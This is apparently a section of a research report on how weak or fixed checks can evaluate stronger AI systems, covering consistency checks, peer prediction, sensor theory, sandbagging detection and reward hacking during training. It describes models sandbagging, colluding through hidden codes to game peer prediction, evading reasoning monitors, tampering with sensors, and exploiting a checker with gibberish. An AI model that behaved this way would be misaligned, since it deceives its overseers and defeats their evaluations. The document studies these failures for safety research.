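Fluri and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to find mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating a board that has no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who should win, so the rating shouldn't change either. The same goes for swapping the two sides' positions, for playing the only legal move, and, very nearly, for playing the move that Leela itself considers best. These are the shares of positions in which the two ratings differed:

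| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended a move, then put them at 0 percent after Black played it. An amateur who could never find the right move can see that one of those ratings must be badly wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Searching eight times as many positions made such failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. An algorithm that looked for them found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

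Language models gave inconsistent answers much more often. In the same 2023 work, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should have added up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of pairs. In addition, 58.8 percent of its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links conditional probabilities. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants, it denied bail to 78 of them but granted it when the researchers made their criminal records worse.

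*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The probabilities it gave an event and its negation should have summed to 1, but more than half of the pairs were at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6. The rules in this test are fixed, but a language model wrote most of the related questions. If that model got a negation slightly wrong, the test would wrongly flag a perfectly consistent forecaster.

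More recent models vary widely in consistency. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee against each model's answers. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, which is as bad as giving an event and its negation a probability of 0.7 each. Irrelevant details could make a model ten times less consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that forecasting systems still commonly break basic consistency rules when asked related questions separately.

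An evaluator can run such checks immediately, which would be useful if consistency predicted accuracy. Among Andrews and Sarkar's models, less consistent models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues found that the relationship depends heavily on the check. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of one rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores. On questions generated from news articles, violations of the negation check had a correlation of −0.36 with Brier scores, so forecasters that failed it more tended to be slightly more accurate.

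Accuracy and consistency may simply improve together as models get better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on forecasting outcomes also reduced contradictions, which the researchers hadn't targeted. Making forecasts more consistent improves accuracy less dependably. When Paleka and colleagues arithmetically adjusted a model's forecasts to agree better, the model improved on the checks they had used but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. The method in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* improved both consistency and accuracy by examining the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts. Repairing forecasts this way takes a capable model, but simple arithmetic is enough to find the conflicts.

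Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a system's answers are correct. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes several such checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150 percent, which is absurd but consistent. A capable liar can also pass by inventing a false picture of the world and calculating every answer from it.

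Tying a distant question to one that resolves soon doesn't necessarily expose a dishonest forecast about the distant one. Suppose a system estimates that a law has an even chance of passing next year, and that the chance of a later disaster is 20 percent if it passes and 80 percent if it fails, or 50 percent overall. The system can understate the overall chance as 20 percent by reporting 10 percent if the law passes and 30 percent if it fails, while still giving the law an even chance. Its answers are consistent, and the only forecast that anyone can score soon, the one about the law, matches its actual estimate. The evaluator needs other information to detect the dishonesty.

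### Peer prediction

Other AI systems are one possible source. Economists developed peer prediction, which rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. A third model, which can be much weaker than either, serves as the predictor (the paper calls it the expert). The predictor doesn't grade anything. It first reads a few earlier questions with both models' answers, to learn how they tend to respond. The software then measures how probable the predictor finds Bob's actual answer, word by word, once with Alice's answer in view and once without it. Alice's score is

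log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

Every participant takes both roles with every other participant, and the scores add up. If there are several predictors, the procedure repeats for each.

A simple example shows why honesty scores better. Suppose Alice and Bob answer yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely, and each is independently right 90 percent of the time. If both are honest, they agree 82 percent of the time. Without Alice's answer, a good predictor gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.5. With it, the probability is 0.82 if they agree and 0.18 if they don't. Alice's score is the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, which is 0.49 when they agree and −1.02 when they don't. She averages 0.22 if she is honest, −0.26 if she tosses a coin, and −0.75 if she always gives the opposite of what she believes.

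Qiu and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. When everyone is honest, a participant's expected score is proportional to the mutual information between its answer and the others', a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't increase this mutual information. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium: no participant can raise its expected score by changing its behaviour alone. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score.

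But other strategies can score equally well. If Alice and Bob both reverse every answer and the predictor learns to expect it, they again agree 82 percent of the time and their scores average 0.22. The theorem also assumes that the participants aim only to maximize their scores, and that they and the predictor use the same correct model of how everyone's answers relate, which a very weak predictor is unlikely to have.

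A second theorem allows different views if there are many participants and predictors, all drawn independently from the same population, and their disagreement is bounded. With four possible answers, bounds on disagreement that add up to 2, a possible gain from lying of 0.1 points and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors. For free-form answers of up to 1,024 characters, it requires roughly 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

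### Peer prediction against judge models

The experiments used far smaller groups, so they largely test the method itself. Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers out of the scoring. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size), to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

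Another test compared honest models with copies instructed to give false but extremely convincing answers. These models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the predictors and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it detected deception better as the gap grew. The paper's experiment with a 405-billion-parameter model tested whether better models get higher scores and involved no deception.

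Qiu and colleagues explain the surprising trend by comparing the predictor to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so another witness changes little. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does much harm, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

Doing better than a judge model doesn't make the method reliable on single questions. With a predictor of 360 million parameters, the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive copy on 78.5 percent of questions. Nor is a weaker evaluator always preferable. The researchers also measured how well each method's scores matched the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 0 means no relation:

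| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because they compare a continuous score with a right-or-wrong grade. The largest judge gave the best result, so a developer who has a trustworthy judge of about the right size should probably use it. Peer prediction with the largest predictor was worse than useless. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the predictor by trying several on tasks with known answers, so in practice the method needs some correct answers, and the chosen predictor may not suit harder tasks.

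How closely the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across mathematical topics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores are also relative, so they can show that one model is more truthful than another, but not that either is truthful enough to use.

By this report's definitions, peer prediction isn't a fixed check. A person can read the scoring rule, which is one line of arithmetic, but the probabilities in it come from a trained model. That model is small, though, and developers can freeze it. For multiple-choice questions, they could replace it with a table of how often Bob picks each option when Alice picks a given one. The whole evaluator would then be a fixed check, but filling the table would take many questions.

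### Collusion and shared mistakes

Both theorems cover the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues found that with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single liar scored worse than the honest participants, but liars scored better once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest participants still scored better when two of the four lied, but results were mixed when three did.

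Those liars had instructions to deceive, but not to help one another. Participants could collude without discussing the question at all. Suppose each ends its answer with the same 20 random-looking binary digits, calculated from the wording of the question by a rule that the predictor can't work out. Without Alice's answer, the predictor has about a one in a million chance of guessing Bob's digits. With it, the predictor can copy them, and Alice gains almost 14 points whether or not her answer is true. The predictor's weakness is a disadvantage here, because Alice would gain nothing from the digits if it could work out the rule. Evaluators could strip out such digits if they noticed them, but a code made of word choices would be much harder to find.

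Honest participants can also cause problems, because the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is false. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can still score well, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the model benefits only if its answer helps the predictor anticipate their mistake. Models often make the same errors, even when different companies built them. If all but one had learnt the same wrong dose of a drug, their answers would predict one another very well, and the model that gave the right dose could get the lowest score.

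## Which failures a sensor can and cannot distinguish

An evaluator that learns only that several AI systems agree can't tell whether they are all correct or all wrong, however intelligent it is. Mahran bases a general theory of evaluation on limits like this. His single-author preprint of October 2026 reports no new experiments, but its proofs are short and its assumptions are explicit.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

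An evaluator's partition divides all possible cases into classes, each made up of cases that look identical to the evaluator. If P(s) is what the evaluator perceives in case s, then s and t are in the same class exactly when P(s) = P(t), and the evaluator must give them the same verdict.

In Mahran's worked example, each case is a solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 cases. A sensor that reads only the answer sorts them into 10 classes, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. A sensor that reads only whether the reasoning is valid sorts them into 2 classes of 10. An evaluator that receives both readings can distinguish all 20 cases.

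Counting pairs shows how much each sensor contributes. The 20 cases form 190 pairs. The answer sensor distinguishes 180 of them and misses the 10 pairs that differ only in their reasoning. The reasoning sensor is much cruder and distinguishes only 100 pairs, but those include all 10 that the answer sensor misses. Adding it therefore removes every blind spot. A sensor that reported whether the answer was even would add nothing, and neither would a brilliant judge who received only the answer. In general, an added monitor increases what a group of monitors can distinguish exactly when it separates two cases that no other monitor in the group separates. (A second copy of a noisy monitor can still reduce random errors, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

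The theory doesn't account for how hard a sensor is to build. A proof checker can check whether a formal proof is valid, but nobody has a simple sensor for valid reasoning in ordinary prose. An auditor that receives a whole solution but can't follow the reasoning can't distinguish any more failures than the answer sensor can.

### Why passing a test sets a floor but no ceiling

Mahran proves two theorems about an evaluator and the system it tests, one of which he calls "emulation from above". If a system can distinguish everything its evaluator can, it can pass every test the evaluator can grade, as long as each question has an acceptable reply. It can also behave exactly like a system that distinguishes no more than the evaluator does. To do this, it only has to work out which of the evaluator's classes a case belongs to and ignore finer differences.

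The other theorem, "detection from below", covers a system that can't distinguish two cases and so must give both the same reply. If no reply is acceptable for both, the system will fail at least one of them when the evaluator tries both.

Suppose an evaluator that reads only answers sends a system one of the 20 solutions and accepts any reply with the same answer. A system that misreads every 8 as a 3 will reply identically to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, so it fails one of them. Now consider two other systems, one that reads both the answer and the reasoning and one that never reads the reasoning. Both always return a valid solution with the right digit, and their replies are identical, so both pass all 20 cases. Passing shows that a system can distinguish the ten answers, but not whether it can distinguish anything more.

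This matters most when developers test a model for dangerous abilities. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows that it doesn't only if the model was trying. A developer who treats failure as a sign of concealment does even worse in the example, flagging the system that misreads 8s and clearing the one that hides what it knows. Adding the reasoning sensor doesn't fix this. If the concealing system keeps returning valid solutions, it now fails whenever the original was flawed, but so does the system that can't read reasoning.

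Several of the assumptions could fail in practice. The theorems assume that two cases either look identical or don't, whereas real perception is a matter of degree. They also assume that a system keeps no memory between questions and always gives the same reply to the same case. If replies are random, a system that can't distinguish two cases may pass both by luck, with probability at most 1/4. Trying each case five times lowers that to less than one in a thousand. A larger problem is that detection depends on the evaluator trying both cases in a pair that the system confuses, and nobody can try every possible input to a language model.

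Emulation isn't guaranteed either. The theorem proves that a suitable strategy exists, but the system may not know enough about its evaluator to find it, or may lack the skill to carry it out. The theory shows what a test can't rule out, but not how often a real system would use such a strategy.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known example of two situations that look identical comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's technical report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. *ELK prize results*, a 2022 post by the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the report, compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and the camera has been made to show it still in place. The images are identical, so a person studying them would conclude that the diamond is safe in both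 worlds.

The AI system may be able to distinguish the two, since it has to predict the effects of its own actions. The report therefore examines whether people could train a component called a reporter to read the system's internal state and answer questions truthfully. But two different reporters would fit the training data: a "direct translator", which answers with what the system expects to be true, and a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the camera. They disagree only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people can't provide the correct answer to train on.

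The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for solving this, paid out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions, and published counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One type rewarded reporters for giving more varied answers, because a human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds. But a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the stories that fit the picture. Another type penalised reporters whose answers changed sharply when the system's internal state barely changed. That fails if the system stores its knowledge in something like sentences, because adding the single word "not" can greatly change a sentence's meaning.

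These counterexamples are informal arguments, and they show only that a failure is possible. The researchers wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected many proposals that might work most of the time.

### More sensors and hidden sensors

Many people first suggest installing more instruments, such as a scale under the diamond, and Mahran works out when this helps. Suppose the audited system controls one sensor, the other sensors are accurate, and the evaluator rejects any combination of readings that no real situation could produce. The system can then disguise one situation as another only if all the sensors it doesn't control give the same readings in both. In the example of the 20 solutions, a system that controls the reasoning sensor can make a flawed solution ending in 7 look valid, but can't make it look like a solution ending in 8.

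By this standard, a log that an AI agent can't alter is more useful than further explanations from the agent, but the explanations are still useful. Mahran discusses experiments by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their written reasoning. The monitor caught most of the successful attempts. It approved 2 to 6 percent of them when the models didn't know about the monitor, and 16 to 36 percent when they knew and tried to hide what they were doing.

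People could also hide the extra sensor, since a system can't plan around an instrument it doesn't know about. But a capable system may find the sensor or infer from people's earlier behaviour that it exists. It might not need to know where the sensor is if it can make every instrument that people might plausibly have installed read "safe". There may also be tampering that no instrument could detect. People could ask another AI system to design an experiment that would expose the tampering, but the experiment might interfere with the sensors.

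A system that learned only from data collected before the sensor existed has less reason to expect it. This protection weakens with use, because whenever people respond to what the hidden sensor shows, their response is evidence that it exists. In the counterexamples, the system must also keep several independent instruments consistent with one another without making any mistakes. A cheap sensor may be worth installing just because it makes that consistency harder to maintain.

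Companies already respond to checks they can see. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than ordinary users did.

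Godinot and colleagues study a regulator who tests whether a model gives favourable answers to two groups of people at similar rates. Suppose the regulator sends 400 queries, half about each group, and the gap is one percentage point above the limit. A company that knows which queries count can pass by changing two answers. The researchers' protocol makes the company answer a much larger set of queries and uses cryptography so the regulator can collect 400 of the answers without the company learning which ones. They prove that a dishonest company must then falsify many more answers to hide the same gap.

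That makes it easier to catch. Suppose the regulator already knows the model's true answers to k of its n queries, and the company can't recognise them. If the company has changed m of the n answers, the regulator finds at least one change with probability

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If the regulator knows 20 of the 400 answers, it has about a 10 percent chance of catching a company that changed 2 answers, and about an 88 percent chance of catching one that changed 40. Comparing the answers takes no intelligence. Cryptography can guarantee that the company doesn't know which queries the regulator will check, but nothing comparable would keep a physical sensor in a vault secret.

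Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues studied the vault problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four collections of texts in which several measurements indicated whether some event had happened. In some cases, every measurement wrongly indicated that it had. The task was to find those cases using a language model that could predict the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible performance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later looked for unusual activity inside models with deliberately planted quirks. Their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Both studies used models much weaker than today's.

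### When a model hides what it can do

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides its abilities, is a practical test of the theory. Suppose a model with advanced hacking skills gives exactly the answers that a much weaker model would give. An evaluator that looks only at behaviour can't tell the two apart, however intelligent it is, because every question and scoring method produces the same evidence for both. If the imitation is imperfect, the evaluator has to ask a question that the two models answer differently and notice the difference. This shows only that the models are different, so the evaluator still needs a reason to think that the model it is testing is holding back.

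A very simple check may detect crude sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that models told to underperform tend to choose particular positions in a list of options. A program could detect this by counting how often a model picks each position. But it would miss a model that copied a weaker one exactly, because both would pick the same positions.

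*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get evidence of sandbagging that behaviour alone doesn't provide. The method adds small random numbers to a model's weights and repeats the test. This noise damages the model, so it should lower the score of a model that is doing its best. If the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever makes it underperform before it destroys the underlying ability, raising the score.

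The researchers tried noise levels from zero up to the point where models stopped making sense, with five sets of random numbers. They then divided the best score by the score without noise. A model that scores 30 percent normally and 45 percent with noise, for example, has an improvement ratio of 1.5. These are some of the results, most of them averages over several runs:

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when trying | Ratio when sandbagging |
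|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Training | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In the last case, nobody told Mistral Large to underperform. It was instructed to do its best work, but it came across a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it did too well.

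Once someone has measured the ratio, a fixed check can use it. Across all 24 combinations of model and test that Tice and colleagues list, the highest ratio for a model that was trying is 1.14 and the lowest for a sandbagging model is 1.18. A threshold of 1.16 would separate them all, but I chose it after seeing the data. The researchers instead trained a small classifier on the ratios, and it was right 96.2 percent of the time on models that weren't in its training data. This doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, because the theorem applies to a model that stays the same and adding noise changes the model. The test requires access to the weights for the same reason.

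### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

Most of the models in the noise experiments had not been trained to fool an auditor. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a preprint led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a harder test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Each team had three or four people. The red team trained two large models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much smaller one unless the input contained a secret trigger. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three models performed at full ability, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

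After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified one model in five correctly, and it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. It then got permission to train the models and spent another 80 hours on them, which raised its score to two in five, slightly worse than random guessing.

The team's two worst misjudgements fit the theory well. Before it could train the models, it put the chance of sandbagging at 25 percent for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and 95 percent for Yew, which was not. The game's rules encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence. Yew was the small model that Cedar imitated, with inactive layers added to make it look bigger. The team expected a large model to be capable, so it mistook Yew's real weakness for concealment.

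| Method | Sandbagging models | Honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading answers, with AI help | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, inconclusive signs in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Oak gained 8 points on hacking, Cedar gained less than Yew | Gains as large or larger |
| Linear probes for deception | High scores on Cedar, no useful signal on Oak | Double negatives set off the probes |
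| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored full performance in both | One model gained 10 points on science questions |
| Training on a different task | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak | Some gains |
| Training to stop refusing requests | No gain | No gain |

Linear probes would have helped with Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them. That caution was reasonable because the same probes produced false alarms on other models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also notes that such probes behave differently from model to model and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

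After the game, the researchers tried adding noise to the models' weights, with disappointing results. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, compared with 1.038 on tasks where the models performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small and inconsistent to identify a single sandbagger reliably. A threshold of 1.16 would have missed the average sandbagging case. The researchers also searched the two sandbagging models for internal features associated with hiding an ability, and found some. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original, honest model was associated with refusing requests, and an auditor could easily have misread it.

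Training on a single correct example worked best by far. It raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, although the blue team ran out of time before trying it on them. The size of the gain doesn't measure how much ability a model is hiding, since the secret trigger raised Oak's score by only 13 points. Nor does a gain reliably show whether a model is sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improve too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to determine whether a model is sandbagging.

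The evaluator in that method is a test score that anyone can compute before and after, and it was more informative than having skilled people and AI agents read the models' answers. But the method still depended on a stronger model to supply the correct example. The result may not carry over to models that choose to sandbag. The red team trained its models to underperform automatically, and such models may be easier to restore than one that reasons about when to hold back. The game also involved only one blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model, which is too little data to estimate any method's error rate.

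### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some people argue that a simple checker can't control a complex system, citing a law that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. The law concerns a regulator meant to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

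Suppose ten kinds of pollutant can enter a water supply, and a treatment plant has two neutralising chemicals. If each chemical leaves a different residue for each pollutant, the ten pollutants will lead to at least five different residues, whichever chemical the operators use for each. To get the same residue every time, they need ten chemicals. They also need a sensor that can distinguish the pollutants, or they won't know which chemical to use.

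But the plant can also shut a valve. Nothing then reaches the public, so the result is the same for all ten pollutants and the condition behind the law doesn't hold. A checker that rejects bad outputs works the same way. An AI agent may have a million ways to overspend, but a spending limit blocks them all in the same way, by stopping the payment.

The law applies fully when rejecting an output isn't enough. Shutting the valve leaves a town without water, and blocking a faulty repair to a power station's software leaves the original fault in place. Fixing a hundred different faults may take a hundred different repairs. Even then, the law requires variety rather than intelligence, and a lookup table with a million entries has more variety than a clever person with ten options.

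### Undecidability applies to intelligent auditors too

Another general objection comes from the theory of computation, which shows that no checker can read any program and always decide correctly whether it will ever reveal a certain password. Suppose a checker could. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program reveals the password exactly when M finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none has.

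Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies these results to AI safety in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of every general AI system without errors, gaps or impractical delays. He also argues that having a second AI system supervise the first wouldn't avoid this limit, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and the same limit would apply to it.

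The first claim is no reason to prefer intelligent auditors to simple ones. Turing's proof covers every algorithm, however large or clever, including any AI system that runs on a computer. If undecidability made auditing hopeless, it would be hopeless for a superintelligent auditor too.

Rice's theorem still allows useful audits, because an auditor can use a checker that sometimes rejects safe programs. For example, a checker can accept only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It will reject some safe programs, but it will never accept an unsafe one as long as the proofs are about the right property. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a single event, such as whether the last payment exceeded 500 dollars.

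This weakens the argument about supervisors. A proof checker isn't a general AI, but it can verify a proof about one if somebody supplies the proof. The argument applies only to a supervisor that must judge every system correctly without help. Intelligence still helps, because a more capable system can find proofs for more programs and so reduce false alarms.

Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state a machine can be in, but even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify a particular finite system at a particular moment, but objects that the verdict may no longer hold after the system next changes itself. He concludes that practical safeguards must give up some generality, speed or exactness.

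One such safeguard is to stop a system from running any new version of its code until someone has proved that version safe. This slows improvement, but a fixed check can enforce it by comparing the code with the approved copy. However, many AI agents keep notes as they work and read them later, and a note can change what an agent does without changing its code. The comparison would not detect that change, so the proof would have to cover every note the agent might write.

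## What happens when systems are trained or selected against a fixed check

A check that measures a system accurately can become much less accurate when people use it to improve the system. Keeping the outputs that pass, or training a system to produce more of them, favours both correct work and incorrect work that the check accepts. Measures in general tend to become less reliable once people treat them as targets, which economists call Goodhart's law.

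Selection can cause this without any training. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 0.5 percent of bad answers, and a system makes 1,000 independent attempts at a task it cannot do. The chance that the check rejects every attempt is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance of at least one false pass is about 99 percent. Anyone who keeps the first accepted answer will almost certainly get a wrong one. Reducing that risk to 1 percent would require a false-pass rate of about 1 in 100,000.

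A slight ability to produce correct answers hardly reduces the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct and the check accepts every correct answer, about 98 percent of the answers it accepts will still be wrong.

Freivalds' test of a matrix product holds up much better because its bound applies to each wrong matrix separately. With 20 fresh rounds of coin tosses per matrix, the chance that any of 1,000 wrong matrices passes is at most one in a thousand. Few checks of AI systems have such a guarantee, and most come with an error rate measured on a sample.

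### An error rate that changes during training

In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same problem several times, a checker scores each answer, and the training software makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi begin with a simple model of what the checker's mistakes do to this process. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the score the checker gives. With the false-pass rate ρ⁺ and the false-alarm rate ρ⁻ defined earlier, the expected score is

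E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

If ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, wrong answers score 0.2 on average and correct ones score 0.9. Training compares answers to the same problem, so the 0.2 they share cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.7, which is J. The model should therefore learn in the right direction, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is 0, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

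Experiments with random errors partly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, making J 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when trained on correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30 percent were reversed, whereas the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse. In code experiments, false passes also did more harm than false alarms at the same J.

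The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Real checkers have blind spots, so the chance of a false pass, ρ⁺(y), depends on the wrong answer y. The measured false-pass rate is the average of ρ⁺(y) over the wrong answers a model gave during measurement, but training pushes the model towards the wrong answers with the highest ρ⁺(y).

For example, suppose a checker raises no false alarms and accepts a wrong answer if and only if it contains a certain phrase. If 1 percent of a model's wrong answers contain the phrase, the measured false-pass rate is 1 percent and J is 0.99. If the model then learns to use the phrase in every wrong answer, the rate rises to 100 percent and J falls to 0, even though the checker hasn't changed.

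Researchers have deliberately built such flaws into an arithmetic checker. With one trigger word, the model's accuracy after training was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when it trained against a clean checker. With another, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The model never exploited a third trigger, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much more reward the trigger earned than an ordinary answer, multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training.

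A model can't learn to exploit a checker's error if it never produces the output that triggers it, so a weak model may train safely against a checker that a stronger one would defeat. This is one way a larger capability gap makes a simple check less reliable. Gupta and Joshi found no theory that predicts how exploitable errors develop during training. The experiments are also narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model.

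### Rule-based and model-based checkers in training

DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train R1, the reasoning model that popularised this kind of training. According to Gupta and Joshi, it chose them because they resist reward hacking. A language model can instead check whether an answer matches the answer key, which allows for more ways of writing the same answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, first on fixed data and then in training. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o to judge which matched the answer key. GPT-4o's judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

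When three popular rule-based checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, about 99 percent or more of the answers they accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86 to 93 percent of the correct answers on average, and 78 to 88 percent on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of the correct answers. One checker rejected "45°" because the answer key gave the same angle as π/4.

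Checkers rejected correct answers more often as the models improved. One checker recognised 92 percent of the correct answers from two newer reasoning models, well below its rate for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the complex problems whose answers the rules tend to misjudge. A checker that works well enough for one generation of models may therefore hold back the next.

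They then combined the two methods. In this hybrid, fixed rules judge each answer first, and a language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. On fixed data, the hybrid recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, while about 98 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. The researchers used several versions to train a 7-billion-parameter model. These are its best average scores on separate tests:

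| Training problems | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid, no exploitation seen | Hybrid that the model exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The 2.3-point gain in the first row took 25.7 percent more training time. The last column gives the results for a checker that the researchers trained for the job. Among answers that the rules had rejected, this training raised the share of correct answers the checker recognised from 49 to 62 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 steps on the first dataset, the reward of the model being trained against this checker rose sharply while the quality of its answers fell. The model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish,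 which the checker accepted.

Huang and colleagues noticed this because GPT-4o separately graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. Neither the rules nor the trained checker revealed it, so without GPT-4o's grades the rising reward would have looked like progress.

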